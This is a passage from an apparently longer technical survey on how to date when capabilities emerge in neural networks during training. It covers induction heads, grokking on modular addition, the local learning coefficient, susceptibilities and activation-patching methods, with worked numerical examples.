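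The prefix-matching score is computed from attention patterns, which are activations, so it measures the weights only indirectly. In small attention-only models, it correlated well with a measure that Olsson and colleagues computed from the weights. But the weight measure assumes the two-head mechanism described above, so it could miss induction heads that work differently. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has such heads, which pass along the position of the earlier occurrence.

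### Do induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the training loss had a small bump. One-layer models had none of these changes.

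The structure also implies which tokens should become harder to predict. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. During the window, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" there because it now predicted "Dursley" again, but it got better at completing later mentions of "the Dursleys".

This is still a correlation, and it is measured more precisely in the small models. They had a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, and the changes lined up closely. The larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, had only about 15 checkpoints each, with the step count mostly doubling from one to the next. The whole window is about as wide as one of those gaps, so several unrelated changes could fall inside it and appear simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues also suggest a possible common cause, which is that the network might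 learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general. That would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that help with long contexts.

The first of two causal tests was ablation, which means removing a head's output and measuring what the network can no longer do. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared without the induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. The evidence is weaker for small models that also have MLP layers, which process each token's stream separately, because removing a head can disturb those layers even if the head was unimportant. The largest models had no full set of ablations.

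Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. It does not show that the head's formation caused the capability to develop. The second test addresses this by changing when the heads can form. Normally, a head decides where to attend by comparing a vector from the current token, the query, with a vector from each available token, the key. Olsson and colleagues replaced each key with a blend:

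new key = s × own key + (1 − s) × previous token's key

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. Now a single layer can match on the previous token. One-layer models with blended keys did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

This is good evidence that, at least in small models, the structure's formation determines when the capability emerges. The evidence is slightly less specific to induction heads than it looks, because blended keys would help any mechanism that needs to know the previous token. Olsson and colleagues are also more confident that induction heads explain in-context learning at the time of the jump than at the end of training, since other mechanisms could replace them while the score stays at 0.4 nats.

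### A network that adds on a circle

With induction heads, structure and behaviour changed at nearly the same time. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a case where the two changed at different times. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, which here is also one training step.) Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

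Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents this position by cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It combines the two positions using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar identity for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
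4. It adds up these scores over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would not separate the answers well. For 100 + 20, the wrong answer 15 gets 0.998 at k = 14, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. But it gets −0.990 at k = 35, so combining frequencies makes the correct answer easier to distinguish from wrong ones.

Several tests support this account. A sum of such cosines at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions that carry the five frequencies from the last hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from assigning equal probability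 to all 113 answers.

### Measuring the algorithm before it shows

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They built two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a jump and are causally linked to it.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies. It falls when the algorithm alone can solve the task. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only those waves. A memorised answer should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting five of them should barely raise the loss of a network that relies on memorisation. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm for pairs it had memorised.

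| Phase | Epochs | Training and test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | High | Falls | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both flat | Starts to fall | Rises | Falls smoothly |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls sharply |

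During circuit formation, the network is building the algorithm that will later solve the test, but the ordinary loss curves don't show it. The test loss stays high because the memorised part is still there. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to related mathematical operations, describes the memorised part as noise that hampers the general algorithm. There are 112 wrong answers, so even a little noise can push one of them ahead of the correct one. If the noise were random, the largest boost to any wrong answer would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations.

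The cleanup depends on weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero during training. The algorithm works with smaller weights than the memorised answers require, so once it works, weight decay favours it and shrinks the rest. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together, without the delay. The long gap between the structure forming and the behaviour changing therefore comes partly from the training setup.

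The structure has no single date of emergence either. Excluded loss starts to rise at about epoch 1,400 and levels off at about 9,400, and the definition of the structure gives no reason to choose a particular point in between. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the researchers as finding when the general circuit was fully formed and more effective than memorisation. That would put the date near the end of the range, much closer to the jump in test accuracy.

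Other measurements of the same weights give a late date too. Nanda and colleagues tracked how concentrated the network's input and output weights were on a few frequencies, and this concentration rose sharply only during cleanup. The sum of squared weights also fell fastest then. Dating the capability by the sharpest change in either measure would place it at about the same time as the jump in test performance and miss the 8,000 epochs of preparation. A gradual structural measure can therefore change well before behaviour does, even when an abrupt one from the same run changes at the same time as behaviour.

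Both progress measures can also be computed only after training, because the five frequencies come from the finished network. They apply only to this task, because the Fourier method is specific to modular addition, as *A Toy Model of Universality* notes.

### Borrowing the order parameter from physics

Lubana and colleagues try to generalise the link between structure and behaviour. Their definition of emergence requires the network to learn a structure, but it does not define "structure" formally. To make structure measurable, they borrow from physics the idea of an order parameter, a quantity that tracks how ordered a material is. When a liquid freezes, for example, physicists can measure how regularly the bonds between its particles line up. A network's order parameter should likewise track one structure that many tasks need.

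Their artificial language had 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. The transformer learned to write sentences freely, to unscramble shuffled ones, and to write sentences containing given words. It saw new sentences at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorise and the explanation for grokking does not carry over. Training went through three phases:

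- At around step 100, the network learned to write grammatical sentences. The share of words it put in the right place when unscrambling began to rise at the same time.
- At around step 1,000, it went from almost never to almost always choosing subjects, verbs and objects that can go together. Unscrambling and writing with given words improved suddenly soon afterwards.
- After roughly 10,000 steps, it began to learn which descriptions fit which entities. Its accuracy had stayed a little above 10%, the chance level with ten classes, and now climbed to 30–35%. Remembering the pairs it had seen would have allowed 20% at best.

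Lubana and colleagues used grammar and the two kinds of matching rule as order parameters, but measured them mainly by checking the sentences that the network wrote. They were therefore comparing broad behavioural tests with narrower ones, which is weaker evidence of an internal structure than the ablations for induction heads or modular addition. However, they also found that attention patterns changed quickly during the first phase and came to reflect the grammar of the sentence.

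They explain the third phase with percolation, the theory of when scattered links join up into one large cluster. Each entity and each property is a point, and a link joins an entity to a property it has appeared with. If the network has seen that men walk, that men can be stoic and that lawyers walk, a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "stoic", and the network can infer that pair without having seen it. With E entities and K properties, a large cluster appears once there are about √(EK) links. For 100 entities and 10,000 properties, that is 1,000 of the million possible links.

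The theory predicts that the transition step should grow with the square root of K, so four times as many properties should double it. The experiments matched this prediction for the rule about descriptions. The step for unscrambling sentences that depend on the rule grew with K to the power 1.5 instead, so four times as many properties would multiply it by eight. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities.

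If the two exponents hold, the gap between learning the rule and being able to use it widens as the language grows, so the time when the structure appears becomes a worse guide to when the capability emerges.

### A definition based on mechanisms

*From Approximation to Emergence* defines mechanistic emergence more formally. Let s be whatever is increasing, such as training time or model size, let A(s) be the average score on a task, and let H(s) be a mechanism inside the network. The capability is mechanistically emergent if

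H(s) → H(∞) and A(s) = Φ(H(s)) + a remainder that shrinks to zero

where Φ is some function, and the final mechanism H(∞) differs in kind from the one at small s. In words, the mechanism settles into a new form, and its state eventually determines the score.

Under this definition, a researcher has to decide what belongs to the mechanism. In modular addition, H has to include both the Fourier algorithm and the memorised part that interferes with it, because at epoch 9,400 the Fourier circuit was in place but the test loss was still high. The definition doesn't give a date, because it describes a limit and sets no threshold for "differs in kind", and the Fourier algorithm and the memorised answers coexisted for thousands of epochs.

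The book's list of evidence is more useful in practice. It consists of a simple internal feature or circuit that predicts the ability, an ablation that removes the ability, an intervention that restores it, and a mathematical model that predicts the threshold. None of the three cases has all four.

| Evidence | Induction heads | Modular addition | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal feature predicts the ability | Yes | Yes | Partly, as the measures come mainly from outputs |
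| Removing it removes the ability | Yes, in small models | Yes | No test |
| Restoring it restores the ability | Partly | Partly | No test |
| Model predicts the threshold | No | No | Yes, for how one rule's date changes with K |

The partial result for induction heads comes from a comment by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Scherlis reports replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a simple rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause, and letting the rule match longer patterns recovered another 10%. For modular addition, the five frequencies alone are enough to solve the task, but nobody in that study put them into a network that lacked them.

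### Unnamed and unused structures

Researchers can use a network's internal structure to date a capability only if they know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand one small network trained on one task, and they expect larger models to use more and larger circuits. If a search for induction heads finds none at step 5,000, the network could still be doing the same job in a way the search does not cover.

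Olsson and colleagues came across an unnamed structure of this kind in a six-layer attention-only model. One head, which was not an induction head, developed during the second half of training. Removing it changed the model's predictions much as undoing the earlier jump would have, but they could not say what the head was for. A history of this model based only on induction heads would leave it out.

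The opposite error is to count a structure that is present but that the network doesn't use for the task. A head can attend to the right token even if later layers don't use its output, and its prefix-matching score would be just as high as if they did. Removing the head is an imperfect check because a similar head may compensate, making the removed one look unimportant. In one six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others, and Olsson and colleagues list this among the results they can't explain.

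## Tracking the shape of the loss around the parameters

A parametric criterion that doesn't depend on naming a particular structure must use a property that every network has, such as the shape of the loss around its current weights. At some settings of the weights, many small changes leave the loss almost the same, while at others nearly every small change raises it. If a new mechanism forms, the number of weights that must hold particular values should change, and so should this shape, even if nobody knows what the mechanism does.

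### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure this shape with a number called the local learning coefficient, or LLC. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same outputs. Start at a minimum, a point where no nearby weights have a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, the volume shrinks according to

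V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, λ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify weights with half the excess loss.

Three simple losses, each with a minimum at zero, show how this works:

- The loss w² is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2.
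- The loss w⁴ is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.
- The loss w₁²w₂² is below ε when the product of the weights is smaller than √ε in size. Take the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, and look at one quarter of it. If w₁ is below √ε, any w₂ will do, which gives an area of √ε. If w₁ is larger, w₂ can go up to √ε/w₁, which adds √ε × log(1/√ε). The four quarters together have area 4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so the LLC is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2.

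| Loss | Volume at ε = 0.01 | Volume at ε = 0.0001 | LLC | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |

The first and third losses have the same LLC, but over this range the first volume shrinks tenfold and the third only about sixfold. The LLC describes the limit of very small ε, and at larger ε the logarithm still affects the volume.

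The third loss is, up to a factor of two, the loss the two-weight network would have if the correct output were always 0. With the original target, the minima lie along the curve ab = 1. The loss is constant along this curve and rises quadratically away from it, so the LLC is 1/2. In general, each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the LLC, and each direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing.

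Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates does not alter the LLC. Rescaling the two-weight network therefore leaves the LLC unchanged, although it changes the distance the weights travel.

A more familiar way to describe the shape of a loss is the Hessian, the table of its second derivatives, which measures curvature. The curvature is zero both for w⁴ at w = 0 and for a weight that has no effect on the network's output. The Hessian is therefore the same in both cases, although they contribute 1/4 and 0 to the LLC. Conversely, 100w² has a hundred times the curvature of w² and the same LLC, because its low-loss interval is narrower but shrinks at the same rate.

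### Estimating the LLC from a checkpoint

Nobody can measure the volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander near the checkpoint:

estimated LLC = nβ × [average of L(w) − L(w*)]

- L(w*) is the checkpoint's loss on a set of n examples.
- L(w) is the loss on the same examples after moving the weights to a nearby point w.
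- The average is over random points, drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first part of the exponent favours points with a low loss and the second favours points close to the checkpoint.
- β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours a low loss. The default is 1/log n.
- γ, the localisation strength, sets how strongly the draw favours points near w*.

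The points come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at every step. Here, each step also includes a term that pulls the parameters back towards the checkpoint.

The formula gives the right answers for the simple losses. Without γ, if the loss is w², then w follows a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

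Lau and colleagues also tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but compute only a linear function. The exact coefficients of these networks are known, and the estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Other networks usually have no known exact value to check against, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between closely related models and giving less weight to the absolute numbers.

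### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout training and divided training into stages, with a boundary wherever the LLC curve went flat.

The idea comes from a result about Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible weights by how well they explain the data. With n examples, it favours the region where

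n × loss + LLC × log n

is lowest, leaving out smaller terms. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 20 higher. The simpler solution wins until n reaches about 19,800, and then the more accurate one takes over. If training went through a series of such switches, the LLC would stay level while the network kept one solution and change as it moved to the next. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, however, and Hoogland and colleagues offer this as an analogy rather than a proof.

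Their first model was a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, trained for 50,000 steps. It had five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Change in structure | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | None reported | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Begins to use the positions of tokens; heads of the later induction circuit start to connect | Predicts common sequences of three and four tokens |
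| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token strengthen | No separate change reported |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form | In-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None found | None found |

The second model had about 50,000 parameters and was trained on linear regression. Each sequence contained input-output pairs related by a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict about zero, the best guess without using the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on inputs much larger than usual, while many weights in its normalisation layers fell to zero. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

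The best evidence that the boundaries match changes in the model's behavior comes from the end of LM1. Around step 900, the language model's predictions came closest to those based on the current token alone, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. At about the same step, removing its information about token positions began to hurt its performance. The evidence for the later boundaries is weaker, because Hoogland and colleagues found the stages first and then looked for changes within them. A stage lasting thousands of steps will probably contain some change if one tries enough measurements. Comparing the real boundaries with randomly placed ones would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

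A researcher can't tell from the direction of the LLC curve whether the model gained or lost an ability. The LLC fell during LM3, while part of the induction circuit was forming, and also in the regression model's third and fourth stages. Hoogland and colleagues can't fully explain these falls, although normalisation weights going to zero would make the outputs insensitive to many other parameters.

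They repeated both experiments with five seeds. The first four language-model stages appeared in every run, but LM5 split into further stages in three of the five. They drew no conclusion from the split because the estimates were noisy late in training. All five regression stages appeared with every seed. This is good evidence that the shape of the LLC curve is repeatable, but their account of what changed in each stage comes mainly from one run of each model.

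In the regression model, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, two common summaries of curvature, showed only one of the four boundaries. The ordinary loss curve clearly showed two, so the LLC added the most information late in training.

### How much the estimates depend on the method

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and placed boundaries where its slope against the logarithm of training time reached zero. Where the curve only paused before continuing in the same direction, they had to choose how small a slope counted as flat. A peak or trough falls at the same step whether time is on a linear or logarithmic axis, but a pause may count as flat on only one of them. They acknowledge that checkpoint spacing, smoothing, the choice of axis and the cutoff for flatness can all move the boundaries.

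More basically, the LLC is defined only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The two-weight network starts near a = b = 0, where increasing both weights lowers the loss, so the LLC isn't defined there. The estimator still returns a number. If the loss near a checkpoint is a straight slope, gw, the random points drift toward lower loss and the estimate is −(nβg)²/γ, which is negative and so can't describe how any volume shrinks.

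Increasing γ holds the points closer and reduces this error, but it also lowers the estimate at a real minimum. For the loss w², the estimate becomes ½ × nβ/(nβ + γ/2). If γ is twice nβ, the estimate is 1/4, which is the exact value for w⁴. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the compromise as choosing a region large enough to capture the minimum but too small to include its neighbours.

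Hoogland and colleagues reply that the method works in practice. Lau and colleagues got accurate values at weights found by ordinary training, which were not exact minima, and another study of small networks found sensible estimates throughout training. In Hoogland and colleagues' own experiments, strong localisation gave stable curves. They suggest that the estimator might be measuring a different loss surface, where the current weights are at a critical point, but they call the theory an open problem. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the localising term ad hoc. It proposes instead measuring the volume of weights that give similar outputs, which doesn't require a minimum and takes fewer samples.

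The sampler settings matter even at a true minimum. Hoogland and colleagues report that some estimates grew without limit because the gradient steps were too large, while others never settled because the steps were too small. They also describe random walks that escaped to a better solution because γ was too low. Settings that worked at the end of training could fail earlier, so the researchers also checked some earlier checkpoints.

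For the language model, they also set nβ to 100/log 100, or about 21.7, because the default value made sampling harder. At that setting, an estimate of 20 means that the nearby networks have a loss 0.92 nats higher on average. This region is wide compared with the limit in the LLC's definition, so the estimate may describe the loss surface at a different scale from the exact LLC. Using the same settings and random noise at every checkpoint makes the curve smoother and easier to compare across time, but doesn't remove errors that all the checkpoints share.

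Larger models provide some independent evidence. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the LLC at checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed finer rounding to stay within that limit, as the theory predicts, and the relationship was close to linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98). Any two quantities that rise steadily during training would show some of this agreement. Urdshals and colleagues also caution that the estimates depend on the sampler settings and probably differ from the true values.

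Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the LLC to predict which of two algorithms a network would learn. The networks were trained to judge whether brackets were properly nested, but they could also fit the training examples by checking only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal. Adding sequences that were nested except for two extra closing brackets raised the LLC of networks that checked nesting and hardly changed it for networks that counted. According to the theory, training on the new data should therefore favour counting. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, whereas some of those trained on the original data learned to check nesting.

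Wang and Murfet intended a second dataset to raise the LLC of the counting networks so that more networks would learn nesting. Instead, it lowered the LLC of both the counting and the nesting networks, and lowered it more for nesting. More networks did learn nesting, but for a different reason than planned. The results support a link between the LLC and what gradient descent learns, but they also show that the effect of new data on the LLC is hard to predict.

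### Which data a component responds to

Even an accurate stage boundary doesn't show which capability changed. Hoogland and colleagues had to use separate tests to interpret each stage, and they expect only large changes to show up in the LLC of a whole network. So there might be a boundary when in-context learning develops but none when arithmetic improves slightly.

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more specific measure of how a small change in the training data would affect one part of the network, such as an attention head. When the head's weights vary randomly and all other weights stay fixed, the loss rises by some average amount. The head's susceptibility is the rate at which that amount would change as slightly more of one kind of text was mixed into the data. This is approximately the rate at which the head's own LLC would change.

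No retraining is necessary, because the susceptibility of a head to one token in its context can be calculated from random changes to the head's weights:

susceptibility = −covariance(rise in overall loss, loss on the token − overall loss)

Suppose three changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on one token by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The token's loss minus the overall loss then rises by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance between this difference and the overall loss is 0.0067, so the susceptibility is −0.0067. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive one as a sign that it suppresses the token.

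A positive susceptibility alone doesn't show that the head opposes a prediction, because the sign is relative to the average token. If the three changes didn't affect the loss on the token, its susceptibility would still be +0.0067, even though the head had nothing to do with predicting it.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, applied susceptibilities to the same 3-million-parameter language model during training. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues plotted these lists as points on a map at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, using UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.

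At step 900, different kinds of token were mostly mixed together on the map. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, tokens that completed a repeated sequence separated from the rest and the map became thicker. The share of these tokens' variance along the second main direction of the data rose from 2.3% to 6.4% over the same period. The heads of the induction circuit stood out from other heads in that direction, so the change on the map reflected an already known circuit.

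Average susceptibilities for repeated sequences began rising slowly around step 2,000 and rapidly sometime before step 10,000. Connections between the induction circuit's heads also strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, but prefix-matching scores and in-context learning changed mostly during LM4. Dating the circuit from the start of the slow rise therefore places it at least 6,000 steps earlier than dating it from LM4.

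Wang and colleagues also found a structure they weren't looking for. By step 9,000, spaces that followed other spaces had formed a separate cluster, which later became what they call the "spacing fin". Tokens further out along the fin tended to follow longer runs of spaces, so the model may have learned to count them. The maps were similar across four seeds. Wang and colleagues can't yet explain how the model would count the spaces, and they warn that UMAP distorts distances and that the fin probably depends on how the model splits text into tokens. The fin is a good reason to test whether the model can count spaces, but it isn't enough to show when that capability emerged.

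Wang and Murfet tested whether susceptibilities identify the data that a structure depends on. They retrained the language model with different weights on the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, with four runs per setting. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and giving them two or four times the usual weight made the heads form sooner. This supports the method, although a researcher who already knew about induction heads could have chosen many of the same tokens by hand.

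Work on larger models has so far mostly studied fully trained networks. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters with recognisable themes, such as brackets that open a function call. About half matched features that another method had found in the activations of a larger Pythia model. The clusters also persisted when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

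A search for new clusters in the larger models found only 241 to 358. Larger models could respond to more patterns and still give fewer clusters, because sampling is harder with more parameters and the clusters may blur together. The number of clusters is therefore a poor measure of how many capabilities a model has. Gordon and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated the method on frontier models.

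## Testing whether an internal change reaches the output

A new structure in the weights, or a new shape in the loss around them, is evidence that something in the network changed, but not that the network uses the change for a particular task. The interventional criterion tests for use by editing an internal state and measuring the output. Running the same test at every checkpoint shows when that use began.

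### The procedure

The steps below use indirect object identification, where the model should complete "When Anna and Tom got home, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna".

1. Name the variable. Here it is which of the two names is repeated, because the model should answer with the other one.
2. Build pairs of prompts that differ only in that variable. Changing the second "Tom" to "Anna" makes "Tom" the right answer. Call the original the clean prompt and the changed version the corrupted prompt.
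3. Choose a site, such as one layer's residual stream at the last token, and an edit to make there.
4. Choose a readout, such as the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom".
5. Run the model with and without the edit, and average the change in the readout over many pairs.
6. Repeat step 5 with random edits of the same size at the same site. Their effects form the matched null.
7. Do all of this at every checkpoint, with the same prompts and rules. The onset is the first checkpoint where the edit moves the readout as the task requires, by more than the null can explain, provided the effect lasts.

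The effect of an internal change should be measured on different prompts from those used to choose where to make it, because the best of many sites looks good partly by luck. Dahiya and Blondin studied why Pythia gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one early in training. They tested all 144 attention heads of the official 160-million-parameter model on one set of prompts and kept 21, then ranked those on a second set and measured the effect on a third.

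They also found a weakness in the usual readout, which subtracts the wrong name's logit from the right name's. It can rise even when some unrelated name gains more than the right one. Their stricter readout instead subtracts the larger of the wrong name's logit and the logit of a third name that isn't in the prompt. Editing the selected heads clearly improved the usual readout in all four models they tested, but the stricter one in only two.

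### Kinds of edit

Ablation removes a site's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average over many prompts. An average is usually safer because the network may never produce a zero there. Dahiya and Blondin averaged each head's output over prompts without a repeated name, so that the replacement did not favour any particular name.

Activation patching copies an activation from one forward pass into another. A researcher can copy the whole activation or only the part along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and p is the amount of an activation along v, the second kind of patch is

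new activation = old activation + (p in the source run − p in the old run) × v

Steering adds λv, a fixed multiple of a direction v, to the model's activations without a second prompt. Xun steered along the directions that probes use.

An interchange intervention is an activation patch that tests a prediction about the network's output. The researcher specifies an algorithm that could solve the task, sets one of its variables to the value it takes on another input, and makes the matching patch in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the same answer as the algorithm. Some papers call any activation patch an interchange intervention.

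Ablation can show that the network needs something at a site, but not what the site carries. The other edits test what it carries. If a site carries the repeated name, replacing that name with a different one should change the answer in a predictable way. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit should change the target information without corrupting the rest.

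### The recovery score

Patching results usually appear as a fraction. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, copies in an activation from the clean run, and computes how much of the clean behaviour comes back:

recovery = (patched readout − corrupted readout) / (clean readout − corrupted readout)

Suppose the readout is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after patching. Recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference.

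The score works well for a finished network, but it can mislead across checkpoints because its denominator changes during training. In the two-weight network, patching the hidden value from x = 1 into a run with x = −1 changes the output from −ab to ab, which is the clean output. Recovery is therefore 1 at every checkpoint, including the first, when the output is only 0.0001. The score measures the share of the behaviour that passes through the site, which here is always all of it. The raw change in the output, 2ab, follows the learning curve.

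The denominator can also be close to zero. If an early checkpoint scores 0.05 on the clean prompt and −0.05 on the corrupted one, a random disturbance of 0.1 counts as full recovery. If the model scores the wrong name above the right one, as Pythia-160M does around step 2,000, the denominator is negative. For example, if the clean readout is −0.75, the corrupted readout is +0.75 and the patched readout is 0, the recovery is again 0.5, even though the patch moved the model away from the right answer.

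*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) limits the recovery score to between 0 and 1, which makes error bounds easier to calculate. This also sets every harmful effect to zero, which pushes the average up. If the true recovery is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the limited score averages about 0.2. When dating a capability's emergence, it is safer to apply the onset rule to the raw change in logits and report recovery beside it.

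### The matched null

Xun compares the effect e of an edit with the effects of random edits at the same site and of the same size:

z = (e − mean of the random effects) / (standard deviation of the random effects)

The following invented results show how this gives a date.

| Step | Effect of the edit | Mean of random effects | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
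| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 3.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5.0 |

With a cutoff of 2, the effect at step 2,000 is outside the null but doesn't last, so the onset lies between steps 3,000 and 4,000. The null also widens during training, so it has to be measured again at each checkpoint.

*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) used a binary search to set the strength of each edit, real or random, so that they all moved the hidden state the same distance. Using the same coefficient for every edit would not have guaranteed this.

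Random directions are also a fairly weak comparison. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given direction, so most random edits barely change what the network uses. If editing a chosen direction has a larger effect than editing random ones, that direction matters, but it might matter for a different variable. A stricter comparison is to repeat the whole search for a direction with shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights or on a partly trained checkpoint. Anyone studying when a capability emerged already has such networks among the saved checkpoints.

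Dahiya and Blondin's results show what we can and can't conclude from a null result. They edited the residual stream of Pythia-160M in layers 3 to 5, at the second mention of the repeated name. One edit copied in the state from a prompt with a different name at that position, and the other replaced the state with random numbers.

| Checkpoint | Change in readout from the patch | Change from random replacement |
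|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | +0.953 | +0.920 |
| End of training | −4.123 | −4.126 |

Compared with the random replacement, the patch has almost no additional effect at either checkpoint. The effect therefore came from removing the original state, not from inserting a particular name. The network does not ignore this state, since destroying it helped the model early on and harmed it later.

The random vectors had the same length as the activation they replaced, but this doesn't make the edits the same size. A random vector is typically about 1.4 times that length away from the original, whereas the state from a similar prompt may be much closer. Random replacement also changed the readout at the token after the first mention of the repeated name, by −0.815 at step 2,000 and by −4.450 at the end. An effect of the size seen at the second mention is therefore not distinctive, but the second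 mention was the only tested position where the effect changed sign.

*Prune to Probe* (2026) rejects any state where the effect of random edits exceeds a set limit, even if the real edit has a much larger effect. This rule excludes fragile states that react to any disturbance. It would also reject the second mention of the name, so it is better suited to testing a claim about what a state carries than a claim that the network needs it.

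### Choices that move the date

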